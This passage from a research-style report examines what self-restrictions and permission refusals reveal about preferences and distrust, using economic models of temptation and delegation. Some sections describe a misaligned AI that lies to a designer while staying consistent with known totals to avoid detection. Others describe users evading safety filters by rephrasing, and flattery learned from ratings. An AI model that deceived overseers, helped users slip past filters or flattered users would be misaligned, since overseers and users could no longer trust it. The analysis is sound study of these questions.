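Someone who never restricts themselves may still be tempted, since people who don't foresee their self-control problems see no need for restrictions. Most people probably foresee part of the problem. Carrera and colleagues used a model in which people multiply all later benefits by a number β when they decide what to do now. A person with β = 1 sticks to their plans, and lower values mean more weight on the present. They estimated that members' average β was 0.55, but that members expected their future selves to act as if it were 0.84.

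The following calculation uses their estimates but isn't in their paper. Members value the long-run benefit of a gym visit at $9.66. When it's time to go, the benefit feels like $5.31 (0.55 × $9.66), but they had expected it to feel like $8.11 (0.84 × $9.66). Whether they go depends on how much effort the visit takes that day, measured in dollars.

| Effort of the visit | What the member wants in advance | What the member expects to do | What the member does |
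|---|---|---|---|
| Below $5.31 | Go | Go | Goes |
| $5.31 to $8.11 | Go | Go | Stays at home |
| $8.11 to $9.66 | Go | Stay at home | Stays at home |
| Above $9.66 | Stay at home | Stay at home | Stays at home |

The member breaks their plan to visit whenever the effort is between $5.31 and $9.66, but foresees this only when the effort is above $8.11. If all levels of effort in that range are equally common, they foresee 36% of the planned visits they will miss. Those foreseen misses are the only reason they would want to commit.

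Uncertainty lowers the demand for commitment further, as Strotz thought. *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same paper, shows that in a standard model of this kind people are unlikely to want commitment if they are at all uncertain about the future.

People may also let someone else restrict them. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018), the economist David Laibson argues that private institutions often force people to do what they would otherwise put off, without advertising it. Workers, customers and students accept the limits by joining, without asking for commitment. If Ana picked a meal service that happens to sell no desserts, she would never need to delete one. A vendor's limit normally reveals nothing about the user, but this one would if Ana had chosen the service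 because of it.

### Commitments that are too weak

Partial naivety can also lead people to commit when they shouldn't. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, worked with a bank in the Philippines and 913 people in low-income areas, each of whom drew up a savings plan. Half of them could open an account that committed them to regular deposits, with a penalty they set themselves and paid to charity if they defaulted. Of those offered the account, 27% opened one. People offered the account saved 429 pesos more on average than a control group, which saved 27 pesos. But 55% of those who opened the account defaulted and paid between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

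More than half of the defaulters stopped right after opening the account, and most other clients finished their plan in full. Bad luck could explain some defaults, but defaults caused by bad luck would probably be spread across the plan. John argues that many people defaulted because they chose penalties too small to keep them saving.

John measured how aware people were of their self-control problem by combining a test of whether their choices changed with the delay and a measure of how tempted they felt. Among people whose choices were equally inconsistent, the more aware were less likely to open the account. If they did open one, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. John interprets this to mean that the more aware people could tell when a commitment was too weak for them and avoided it.

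People who foresee more of their own temptation aren't always more likely to commit to a restriction. Those who foresee none of it don't commit, and those who foresee only part of it are drawn to weak commitments that they then break. People who foresee all of it may refuse the same commitments because they know they would fail. A mild restriction therefore doesn't show that the temptation is mild. If Ana deletes cake from a list but can restore it in two taps, she may be strongly tempted and overestimate how much the two taps will deter her.

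Failures like these are common. John's review of other studies includes one in which 11% of smokers agreed to forfeit their savings if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Of those who agreed, 66% failed. By contrast, Ek and Samahita (2023), in *Too much commitment?*, let people pay for a device that might remove tempting YouTube videos during a tedious task, and many of them overestimated how much they needed it. A restriction therefore shows at most what the person believes about their temptation.

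### Commitment in front of an audience

Some people restrict themselves to impress others. In Exley and Naecker's *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices* (2017), 60 Stanford students who had signed up for workshops could choose to lose some or all of a $15 gift card if they didn't turn up. 41% put some money at stake when nobody running the workshops would learn of their choice, compared with 65% when the organiser would see it. The sample is small and the difference only marginally significant, but the effect is plausible because risking money could show the organiser that students valued the workshop, even if they then had to miss it.

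For self-control problems, an audience seems to have the opposite effect, discouraging people from restricting themselves. *Going beyond the "self" in self-control* (Kristal and Zlatev, 2024) reports seven studies on how observers judge people who use commitment strategies. In a trust game with real payoffs, participants placed less trust in people who had chosen such a strategy than in people who had chosen to rely on willpower. The same pattern appeared across four areas of life and was clearest in judgements of integrity. Observers objected more to people choosing the strategy than to people using it, partly because they took the choice as a sign of past failures. In the last study, people chose commitment more often in private than in public.

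Medical Xpress' *People who use willpower alone to achieve goals, resist temptation* describes research involving more than 2,800 people in the United States. Most of the experiments used hypothetical cases. In one, a person trying to avoid food or alcohol either relied on willpower or paid $5 for every lapse. Observers had less trust in people who used commitments like this payment, even when they recognised that commitment worked better than willpower. This may be another reason people rarely restrict themselves. Kristal's *Essays on Precommitment* (2022) also reports two field experiments with 4,459 people, in which emphasising willpower discouraged more effective strategies such as commitment.

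The results from Stanford don't necessarily conflict with these, because people may care how a commitment looks to others. A student who puts money on attending a workshop appears keen, while someone who agrees to pay $5 for every drink appears to have a drinking problem. If so, Ana may be less willing to delete cake from a list her family can see, and an assistant should read less into her leaving it there.

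The observers also had shaky grounds for inferring past failures from the choice to commit. The grocery customers who committed had swapped less often than the others. Even in earlier studies that found the relationship the observers assumed, it was weak.

An AI trained on human writing and human ratings might learn to make the same inference. The two closest studies don't test this conjecture, because neither varies whether a person commits. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) reports that the trust ratings language models gave to people depended strongly on descriptions of their competence, benevolence and integrity, and followed these traits more closely than human ratings did. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026), models played a trust game in which the player deciding whether to trust took on different personas.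 The trustworthiness the models expected varied with the persona, and stereotypes about the persona's warmth and competence explained 81% of that variation.

If models consider integrity when judging users, and have learned from people who see less integrity in those who restrict their own options, they may trust such users less. An assistant with this bias might see that Ana had removed cake from her options and then doubt her unrelated claim that she had paid a bill. Researchers could test for the bias by giving a model pairs of descriptions that differ only in whether someone avoids a website through willpower or with a blocking app, then asking how much it would trust each person with money.

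## When does a restriction show distrust of the AI?

People sometimes restrict an AI because they doubt the choices it would make, just as they restrict themselves when they doubt their own later choices. *Distrust* here means believing that the AI would use an option wrongly often enough that granting it isn't worth the risk. A human can distrust an AI in this sense without suspecting that it means harm.

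Delegation theory deals with this kind of doubt. A principal sets a menu of options and an agent picks from it, but the agent knows more than the principal and wants something different. A longer menu lets the agent use more of what it knows, but also gives it more room to pursue its own aims. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) traces this classical problem to the economist Bengt Holmström.

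### When permission is a good bet

Suppose that deleting a file is worth 2 to the office user if it was right to delete it, and costs the user 8 if it was wrong. These numbers and the calculations with them are worked out here and not taken from a source. If a fraction q of the assistant's deletions would be right, each deletion is worth on average

2q − 8(1 − q) = 10q − 8.

The user should therefore grant permission only if the assistant would be right at least 80% of the time. If it would be right 70% of the time, each deletion would leave the user worse off by 1 on average, so the user should refuse even though most deletions would be right.

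The assistant can thus learn from a refusal what the user believes about it, but not much about the files. Suppose the assistant would delete 90% of the useless files and, by mistake, 20% of the useful ones. If 40% of the files are useless, 75% of its deletions would be right, and the user should refuse, as they should whenever fewer than 47% of the files are useless. An assistant that took the refusal to mean that the files are worth keeping could be wrong about almost half of them.

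The refusal also covers deletions that nobody would dispute. Suppose the assistant is right 99% of the time about exact duplicates and 60% of the time about everything else, and duplicates make up a quarter of what it would delete, so it is right about 70% of the time overall. If the user can only answer yes or no, they should say no, even though permission to delete duplicates alone would be worth 1.9 per file. The assistant can't tell from the "no" whether the user objects to deleting duplicates or had no way to permit only that.

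A user can distrust the assistant's judgement or its aims. An assistant that shared the user's stakes and knew how reliable it was would delete a file only when at least 80% sure. Giving it permission to delete files could then never hurt the user, just as a larger menu is never worse for someone who picks the best option. So a user who goes to some trouble to refuse permission probably thinks the assistant is overconfident or cares too little about mistakes.

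Xu models how knowledge and aims trade off when the owner of an algorithm decides whether to leave a decision to a human expert. The same reasoning applies when a human decides whether to leave a decision to an AI. Each party has a cutoff probability above which it would act. The office user's cutoff is 80%. An assistant that put the harm of a wrong deletion at only 2 would have a cutoff of 50%, so the two would disagree about any file with between a 50% and 80% chance of being useless. Xu proved that delegating is strictly better than deciding alone only if the agent's information can lead to either action and the principal would take the same action as the agent after seeing that information.

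For example, suppose a file is equally likely to be useless or useful, and the user would keep it if the assistant weren't involved. If reading the file moves the assistant's estimate that it is useless to either 95% or 20%, the user would agree with the assistant's decision both times, and permission to delete is worth 0.6 per file to the user. If reading the file moves the estimate only to 70% or 30%, the assistant deletes at 70%, though the user would not, and permission is worth −0.5. The assistant has the same aims in both cases, but the user can accept them only when the assistant is well informed, so a refusal doesn't show that the user thinks its aims are especially bad.

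### What a partial limit shows

Many restrictions leave the AI some choice. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that when the agent's aims are close enough to the principal's, the best menu is an interval, such as every dinner up to a certain price.

Suppose the right amount to spend on Ana's dinner is equally likely to be anywhere from $10 to $30, depending on who is coming. The assistant knows who is coming, but always wants to spend $4 more than Ana would. If Ana's loss grows with the square of the error, the best price cap is $26. The assistant then spends $26 whenever the right amount is between $22 and $30, and $26 is the average of that range. The cap therefore rules out the right amount on one evening in five. The assistant could reasonably infer from the cap that Ana thinks it tends to overspend, but it would be wrong to infer that more than $26 is always too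 much. A minimum price would have suggested that she thinks it tends to underspend.

Other gaps in a menu are meant to make the agent gather information. Ball and Gao (2024) study an agent who has to make an effort to become informed. The principal may remove options from the middle of the range because an uninformed agent would choose them, and removing them gives the agent more reason to find out the facts. Similarly, the office user might forbid the assistant to put files in a "review later" folder if it would otherwise put everything there without reading it. There is nothing wrong with the folder, and the user may trust the assistant to act well once it has read the files.

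A person may also not know whether an AI shares their aims. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who chooses which facts about patients to show an AI, then acts on its report about who needs treatment. A correct treatment counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The designer already knows how many patients need treatment, so a misaligned AI must keep its report consistent with that number to avoid detection.

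Suppose 40% of patients need treatment. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and get 0. The designer shows the AI a trait that 40% of patients have, and the trait marks exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the designer treats those patients and gets 0.4. A misaligned AI reports instead that nobody with the trait needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. This report also implies that 40% of all patients need treatment, so the designer can't detect the lie, treats the 60% without the trait, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

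The designer can limit the damage by limiting how many patients the AI can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only a trait that 1% of patients have, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. It can't make the designer treat the other 99%, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, which the designer knows is false. But an aligned AI can also do correspondingly little good. As the designer worries more about the worst case, the best policy is to stop relying on the AI one group at a time, starting with groups in which nearly everyone or nearly no one needs treatment and ending with those that are close to evenly split.

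Fudenberg and Liang's designer restricts the AI's information, not its actions, but people restrict permissions in a similar way. An office user who lets the assistant delete files only in the downloads folder may be limiting the harm it could do, and may think other folders hold just as many useless files. The user may have chosen that folder partly because it's hard to say in advance which downloads matter.

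### Distrust of the AI and distrust of oneself

Ana may delete cake from the menu because she distrusts her assistant or because she distrusts herself. An assistant that saw only which menus she chose could not tell her reason, even if it saw all her choices.

Suppose Ana knows exactly what the assistant wants. Write c(x) for how good dish x is for her and v(x) for how strongly the assistant favours it. The assistant picks the dish with the highest v, and breaks ties in her favour. A menu M is then worth

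W(M) = the c of the dish in M with the highest v.

This is Strotz's formula for a person who always gives in to temptation, with the assistant's aims v in place of the temptation utility t. Suppose the assistant favours cake because the restaurant pays it a commission. Adding cake to a salad-only list lowers the list's value to Ana from 4 to 1, as it did when she ordered for herself and could never resist cake.

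The substitution works for every menu and in both directions. For any aims the assistant might have, we can imagine an Ana who is tempted in exactly that way, and her ranking of all possible menus would be the same in either case. Asking her to compare more menus would not help us tell the two cases apart.

Economists have long used the first half of this comparison. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, treat a person's earlier self as the principal and the later, tempted self as the agent, and relate the problem to Holmström's. They note that the same analysis applies to citizens who limit a government's spending and to a paternalist who limits someone else's choices. They don't discuss AI, and it is this report's own conclusion that menu choices can't distinguish distrust of an AI from distrust of oneself.

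The conclusion also holds for people who resist temptation with effort. Lipman and Pesendorfer reported that these people's rankings of menus also fit someone who never resists but can't predict how tempted they will be. By the same substitution, they also fit someone who isn't sure what their AI wants.

The assistant's next step depends on which explanation is right. If Ana deleted cake because of the commission, she may be pleased to get cake when she asks for it herself. But if she did so because she can't resist it, her asking for it is what she was trying to prevent.

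Amador and colleagues also show that a very strict limit need not mean strong distrust. In their model, a person is too eager to spend but may also have a real need for money. The later self gives the future a weight of β, where β = 1 means no temptation. If need has only two possible levels, the earlier self should leave the later self a real choice only when β is greater than the low need divided by the high one. If the high need is twice the low one, β must exceed 0.5. If it is only 10% higher, β must exceed about 0.91.

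By analogy, Ana might give her assistant only one dish to choose from because she wants nearly the same thing every night. Even a slight difference between its aims and hers would then be enough reason to give it no choice. So the assistant shouldn't conclude that she thinks badly of it unless it knows that her needs vary.

### How much trust a blanket permission needs

A user who refuses one permission may still rely on the assistant for most other things. Few users could reasonably grant every permission, because that requires extreme trust.

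Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, define the two ideas involved. A principal *values* an agent if, in every decision problem, the principal expects the agent's choice to turn out at least as well as any option the principal could pick. A principal *totally trusts* an agent if, for every quantity X and every number t,

the principal's expectation of X, given that the agent expects X to be at least t, is itself at least t.

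Total trust requires, for instance, that if the user learned only that the assistant expected a deletion to be worth at least 1, the user would also expect it to be worth at least 1. The same must hold for every other quantity. Herrmann and colleagues use Dorst and colleagues' earlier theorem that, when a principal and an agent share the same goals, the principal values the agent if and only if the principal totally trusts it.

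They then prove a version for agents whose goals may differ. If the principal would strictly prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must strictly prefer that act too. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and goals, that when it is indifferent between two acts it sometimes picks each, and that the set of possible acts includes many combinations.

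That richness makes the condition strict. If the agent would pick the wrong one of two acts in even one situation, we can construct a decision problem where the choice matters only in that situation. The principal would rather not delegate that problem, and so doesn't value the agent.

Most permissions cover far fewer problems, so the principal needs much less agreement with the agent. Herrmann and colleagues describe a principal who thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet on it at unknown odds. The agent's estimate is either 60% or 40%, but the principal believes the agent is so underconfident that rain is certain if the estimate is 60% and impossible if it is 40%. The principal should let the agent decide whether to bet, whatever the odds turn out to be. Yet at some odds the agent will turn down a bet that the principal would have taken if they had known the agent's estimate.

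In a still weaker version, the agent may do worse than the principal on some problems as long as it does better on average over the problems likely to come up. In one of the paper's examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, all equally likely. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it and get 0. Deciding for herself, she would always open it and get 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong amounts before deciding. If he shared Alice's goals, he would get her 2.33 on average. But he values every amount 4 too high or every amount 3 too low, so he gets her only 1.92, as calculated from the paper's list of cases. His better information almost makes up for his different goals, so a slightly better informed Bob would be worth delegating to.

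Herrmann and colleagues also consider the agent's *reach*, meaning the problems and options available to it but not to the principal. An office assistant can go through ten thousand files overnight, which the user would never do. This can make delegation worthwhile even if the assistant judges each file less well than the user would. It also means the assistant could repeat a harmful mistake ten thousand times before morning. A user who won't let a fast assistant delete things might well let a slower one with the same judgement do so.

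### Limits that reward misleading requests

Restrictions can also change what people tell an AI. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, studies people who describe what they want to an automated proxy, which then acts for them. Someone, such as the vendor, may add a guardrail that changes what the proxy does. Dube defines three properties of a guardrail for a person with given wishes:

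- It is *binding* if an honest description no longer leads to the best action the proxy could have taken for that person.
- It is *truthful* if the person can't do better by giving a dishonest description.
- It is *capability-preserving* if some description still leads to that best action.

Dube proved that no guardrail can have all three properties. Suppose the best action is still available, but an honest description doesn't lead the proxy to it. Then some other description does, and the person gains by giving that one instead. The theorem assumes that the proxy has a single best action for the person, that the guardrail only removes actions from the proxy's options, and that everybody else's proxies stay the same.

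Suppose the office user wants the assistant to delete drafts more than 60 days old. The table shows three rules the vendor might set, made up to illustrate the theorem.

| Vendor's rule | What happens if the user asks for 60 days | Can the user still get 60 days? | Property the rule lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 30 days to whatever the user asks for | Drafts older than 90 days go | Yes, by asking for 30 | Truthful |
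| Delete nothing less than 90 days old | Drafts older than 90 days go | No | Capability-preserving |
| Delete nothing less than 45 days old | Drafts older than 60 days go | Yes, by asking for 60 | Binding |

The first rule is a problem for reward learning. A user who has worked out the rule will ask for 30 days. If the assistant records this as the user's preference and the vendor later removes the rule, the assistant will delete a month of drafts that the user meant to keep. So before learning from a request, an AI needs to consider which limits the person was trying to get around.

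Dube also proved a version that measures the loss and doesn't assume a single best action. Suppose the user loses at least 3 whenever the result is at least 30 days from their ideal. Then a rule that shifts the result of an honest request by 30 days causes a total loss of at least 3. Under the first rule, an honest user loses 3 but could recover it by lying, while under the second, nobody can recover it. A vendor can choose between these losses or split them, but can't avoid them.

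Dube compares a guardrail to a language model's safety training and filters. If a filter checks an answer only after the model has chosen it, users may be able to get the blocked answer by rephrasing the request. If the model picks the best answer among the allowed ones, users still do best by asking honestly, but some answers become unavailable. Dube tested this prediction by having 25 language models from five providers bid for a client in a simulated auction. When a cap reduced high bids, the client could profit by overstating the item's value. With 17 of the models, the client's most profitable overstatement averaged 76%. Dube imposed the cap, so the experiment shows how the incentive works but doesn't measure any vendor's safeguards.

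### How people react to limits on them

People often take a restriction personally. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in a laboratory game where an agent had 120 points and could transfer any number of them to a principal, who received two points for each one transferred. Before the agent decided, the principal could impose a minimum transfer of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. A selfish agent would give nothing without a minimum, so a principal who expected selfishness would impose one.

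Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum of 5 or 10. With a minimum of 5, the average transfer fell from 25.1 points to 12.2. A minimum of 20 made no significant difference to the average, because it forced selfish agents to give more while others gave less. Most principals who could impose a minimum of 5 or 10 expected agents to give less if they did, and chose not to. When Falk and Kosfeld asked agents how they saw the minimum, most of those who had given less called it a sign of distrust and a limit on their autonomy.

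They seem to have minded the principal's decision to set the limit more than the limit itself. The negative effect disappeared in a further version where everybody had to give at least 10 and the principal had no say in it.

The main result has not replicated well. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 three times, with 364 students in total, using the original software and nearly the same instructions. They then ran the game with 228 more students who received a flat fee whatever they chose. The table shows the average transfers.

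| Experiment | Minimum of 5 imposed | Agent left free | Minimum of 10 imposed | Agent left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and Kosfeld | 12.2 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| Jena, mixed subjects | 13.8 | 16.7 | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| Trento, mostly economics and business | 12.1 | 11.2 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| Jena, mostly economics and business | 15.5 | 20.5 | 13.8 | 16.0 |
| Jena, flat fee | 16.8 | 21.4 | 20.6 | 27.8 |

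In the three paid repetitions, the minimum significantly reduced the average transfer in only one of six comparisons and significantly increased it in another. Some agents gave less when controlled, but usually not enough to outweigh the extra amount the minimum forced others to give. In every paid version, at least half of the principals imposed a minimum.

Students' answers to a questionnaire were much closer to the original study's results. In all five imagined workplaces, they said they would be less motivated by an employer who controlled them than by one who trusted them. The students on a flat fee also gave significantly less under both minimums. People therefore reacted more strongly to control when they had no money at stake. Ploner and colleagues suspect that the original study's large effect came from its particular participants, but they had no information about those participants'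 backgrounds.

### Why an AI should not react in the same way

Withdrawing effort is understandable in Falk and Kosfeld's game. The agent pays for every transfer, so anything above the minimum is a gift, and the agent may feel less like giving to a principal who has shown distrust. An AI whose purpose is to raise the user's reward isn't giving anything away. If the office user refuses to let the assistant delete files, a good summary is still as useful as before, and the assistant should still choose the best option it has left. Writing worse summaries would hurt the user and give them a better reason for distrust.

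The refusal can still be a reason for the assistant to change its behaviour. If the user has watched it work for months and thinks fewer than 80% of its deletions would be right, the assistant should consider that its judgement may be worse than it believed. It might then take more care before overwriting or moving files, since the same mistakes could do harm there. It has less to learn from the refusal of a user who has only read about another company's agent deleting somebody's files.

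A language model could still pick up the human reaction from its training, because it learns mainly from what people write. The students in these experiments described more resentment of control than they showed when their own money was at stake, so a model that imitated such descriptions could react to restrictions more strongly than most people do.

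## What goes wrong when a commitment is read as a preference?

An assistant can accept a restriction and still respond badly because it has misunderstood the reason. Suppose Ana edits her list on Sundays, partly because she fears temptation, and places her own orders during the week. The assistant doesn't account for temptation. It assumes reward-rational choice, meaning that whatever she does is roughly the best thing for her, so it trusts her Sunday deletions and her weekday orders equally. The calculations about Ana that follow are original to this report.

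### Condemning a good option along with a bad one

Suppose the restaurant sells salad, cake by the slice, and whole cakes. Salad has a commitment utility (c) of 4 and a temptation utility (t) of 0. A slice has c = 5 and t = 3, and a whole cake has c = 0 and t = 9.

| Ana's list | What she orders | Value of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 4 |
| Salad, slice | Slice | 5 |
| Salad, slice, whole cake | Whole cake | 0 |

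The restaurant puts slices and whole cakes under a single entry, so Ana has to keep both or delete both. She deletes the entry, which raises the value of her list from 0 to 4. If slices and whole cakes had separate entries, she would have deleted only the whole cakes, and her list would have been worth 5.

An assistant that thinks only in terms of reward would infer that salad is better than either a slice of cake or a whole cake. Salad is better than a whole cake, but the assistant would miss that a slice is better than salad. The mistake matters when the assistant picks a dish itself, for instance when Ana is too busy to order. The assistant wouldn't be tempted to order the whole cake, so it could safely get her a slice, but it gets her a salad.

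An AI can infer very little about the slice from the deletion. If the slice's c were below 6, Ana would still order the whole cake when both were on the list. If it were between 6 and 10, she would order the slice, but resisting the whole cake would take so much effort that she would still rather delete the entry. A slice could therefore be more than twice as good for her as salad.

More evidence makes the assistant's mistake worse. Suppose it knows that a whole cake is worth 0 and thinks a slice is equally likely to be good (worth 5) or bad (worth 1). Ana is just as likely to delete the entry in either case, so the assistant should learn nothing about the slice from a deletion. But if it assumes that she always orders the best dish on the list, it will calculate from the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 that she deletes the entry with probability 0.50 when the slice is bad and 0.27 when it is good.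 One deletion then raises its probability that the slice is bad from 0.50 to 0.65. If the restaurant's app keeps adding the entry back and Ana deletes it five Sundays in a row, that probability reaches 0.96.

### Putting back an option that "she would not choose anyway"

An assistant can also misjudge a deletion by looking only at what Ana orders. In the earlier case, where she always orders salad but loses 2 by resisting cake, the assistant may see no harm in putting cake back on the menu.

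The AI could even run a test by restoring the cake for 30 days. Ana would order 30 salads, and the AI would conclude that the change made no difference, although she had lost 60 units of value. Nearly all the participants in Toussaert's experiment who wanted to remove the tempting story would have passed the same test.

The assistant can't detect this burden if it records only what Ana eats. The theory that Milli uses defines temptation by comparing pairs of a menu and a choice. Cake tempts Ana if she would rather have salad from a menu with only salad than from one that also has cake. If she eats salad on both evenings, only the menu differs, and the assistant hasn't recorded it.

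Restoring an option isn't always harmful. One of the axioms that Milli takes from Gul and Pesendorfer limits when adding an option can make a menu worse. In their formula, the new option must be more tempting than any other. Suppose Ana's list also has an ice cream with c = 0.5 and t = 3. She still orders salad, but the ice cream reduces the list's value to 1, and restoring the cake leaves it there. If she later deletes the ice cream, the assistant's restoration becomes harmful, because the list is then worth 2 with the cake and 4 without it. If Ana has several cravings at once, as in the model by Dekel and colleagues, restoring the cake could hurt her even while the ice cream is on the list.

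### Treating lapses as wishes

Milli's helpful robot, which moves a dieter's Oreos to the kitchen table, makes a third mistake by learning from what the dieter eats when tempted. A tempted person maximises c + t, so a learner that observes only these choices will mistake that sum for the reward.

With all three dishes on the list, the sums are 4 for salad, 8 for a slice and 9 for a whole cake. An assistant that learned from Ana's orders would therefore rank the whole cake first, although it is the worst of the three for her. If she deleted the whole cake from the list and later asked the assistant to surprise her with something from another restaurant, it would look for something like a whole cake.

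This gets worse as the assistant searches more options. An option can rank first because it is good or because it is tempting, and a wider search is more likely to find an extremely tempting one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar problem in systems trained on human preference data. It splits the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. The spurious part comes from qualities that people rewarded in the data but that don't make an answer acceptable in use. Training a model to maximise the total can favour answers with a large spurious part, and the paper gives an example in which this lowers the rate of acceptable answers.

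The same incentive applies to recommender systems. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), Anwar and Hardt showed that these systems can exploit the gap between temptation and welfare by steering people towards options that engage but don't satisfy them. Designers can ask users to reflect while they scroll, as the feed tool in *Compass* (2026) does. Its users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent than other participants did, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Only the improvement in their sense of control over the feed was.

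Flattery by language models may have a related cause. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models an AI that learns from human ratings but has too simple a picture of what people want. If raters tend to favour agreement over correctness, the AI concludes that they value agreement. The paper treats this as a predictable result of the training. As with Ana, a person may enjoy agreement in the moment and still not want an assistant that always agrees.

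### When the simple reading is correct

An assistant that knew Ana's consumption utilities perfectly could use them to predict which lists she would prefer on Sunday. It would value each menu M at

U′(M) = the highest c(x) + t(x) among all x in M.

Milli calls the resulting ranking the *standardized preference*. An untempted person who made the same orders as Ana would rank the menus this way. Milli proved that the standardized preference matches the ranking of a person described by Gul and Pesendorfer's formula only if t is the same for every option or c is a positive multiple of t plus a constant.

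The rankings match in these two cases. If t is the same for every option, the formula subtracts the same amount from every menu and adds it back, so both rankings depend only on the best c. If c = a × t + b for some positive a, the best option is also the most tempting one. Ana's value for a menu is then a times its highest t, plus b, and the assistant's value is (1 + a) times its highest t, plus b, so both rank menus by their highest t.

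Outside those cases, Ana usually wants to shorten some menu, whereas under the standardized preference she never would. The exception is when c is the same for every dish. If salad and cake both have c = 4 but only cake has a positive t, Ana will always order cake, yet every menu is worth exactly 4 to her, so she doesn't mind which dish she ends up with. An assistant that inferred her preferences from her orders would think that cake matters to her, and might pay a high delivery fee to get it.

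The theorem relies on menus that can include lotteries, such as the surprise box that might contain salad or cake. If menus can hold only ordinary dishes, a looser condition is enough for the rankings to match: c and t must put the dishes in the same order. The most tempting dish on any menu is then also the best one, so ordering it does Ana no harm. The simple reading is therefore safe for someone who is tempted only by what is good for them, but people usually use "temptation" to mean a pull toward something worse.

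Milli also measured how quickly the standardized preference goes wrong. For ten items, the simulation drew a c and a t for each from the same bell curve, and then mixed them:

- the new commitment utility was α × c + (1 − α) × t
- the new temptation utility was α × t + (1 − α) × c

At α = 0.5 the two are identical, so the standardized preference is correct. As α rises to 1, the simulated person wants to shorten more and more menus. Milli compared every pair of menus and found that the standardized preference put them in the wrong order more often as α increased.

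The two mixtures always add up to c + t, so the simulated person makes the same second-stage choices at every value of α. Suppose salad has c = 4 and t = 0, and cake has c = 1 and t = 5. Cake then has a consumption utility of 6 and salad has 4, so Ana orders cake. Cake is better for her if α is below 0.625, but above that she would rather not have it on the list. As α rises, the assistant's error can grow from nothing to a complete reversal while her orders stay the same. Milli shows that no learner can recover her Sunday preferences from such orders alone.

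### The long way round to the vegetarian café

An AI does better if it considers temptation as a possible explanation. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a learner that does this for people whose plans change as a reward gets closer. They assumed *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + k × d) of its full value, and a larger k means more impatience. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

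In their main example, a person walks through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards. The numbers here are invented for illustration, with k = 1. A donut gives 8 on arrival and −6 a step later, for a total of 2. The café gives 2 and then 6, for a total of 8. The donut shop is three steps away, and the café is one step beyond it.

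| Plan | Value at the start | Value at the donut shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| Eat a donut | 0.8 | 5 |
| Go to the café by the short route | 1.4 | 3 |
| Go to the café by a route two steps longer | 1.04 | Not applicable |

Evans and colleagues call their naive walker Alice. She takes the short route to the café but goes into the donut shop when she reaches it. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees that she would do the same, so she takes the long route. She has in effect removed the donut shop from her options by walking two extra steps. An AI that took her route at face value might wrongly conclude that she likes long walks.

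The learner starts with a range of possible people, who differ in their tastes, in how randomly they act, and in whether they are patient, naive or sophisticated. It then works out which of them would probably have taken the observed route. From Alice's route, it infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, since she set out for it, but not strongly enough to walk past the donuts.

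The learner also saw one person make three trips, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café by the long route. It estimated a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café. A learner that didn't model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the long route as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, 54% judged that the person preferred the café.

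Neither figure is far above one half, and the human result's margin of error includes an even split. But counting visits alone would have favoured the donut shop by two to one, so the long route evidently had a considerable effect on the results. The learner also became more confident in the café when the researchers gave very random behaviour a lower prior probability.

People don't always think of temptation first. When 120 participants had already seen the walker choose the café twice, and knew that the walker was well informed, they rated explanations based on temptation highest. Other participants, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, more often suggested that the walker hadn't known about the nearer donut shop, liked the farther one better, or had hoped to find the noodle shop open. The learner ranked these explanations similarly. So an assistant that has just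 met Ana has good reason to rank ordinary explanations above temptation, and to revise that ranking as it learns her habits.

Evans and colleagues evaluated their learner against human judgement, but they say that researchers need other standards. People might make the same mistakes as the learner, and the comparison would not reveal those mistakes.

### Mistakes about what was on offer

Even with a perfect model of temptation, an AI can go wrong if it is mistaken about what the person could have done. In the earlier example, slices and whole cakes shared a single entry, so Ana could not delete one without the other. Suppose the assistant models temptation correctly but thinks she could have deleted the whole cake and kept the slice. If a slice had c = 5, that would have been her best option, so the assistant calculates that she would have deleted both with a probability of only 0.27. If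 a slice had c = 1, the probability would have been 0.94. The assistant therefore assigns a probability of 0.78 to the slice being bad, which is further from the truth than the 0.65 it reached after one deletion when it knew nothing about temptation.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020). In their opening example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper bag with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

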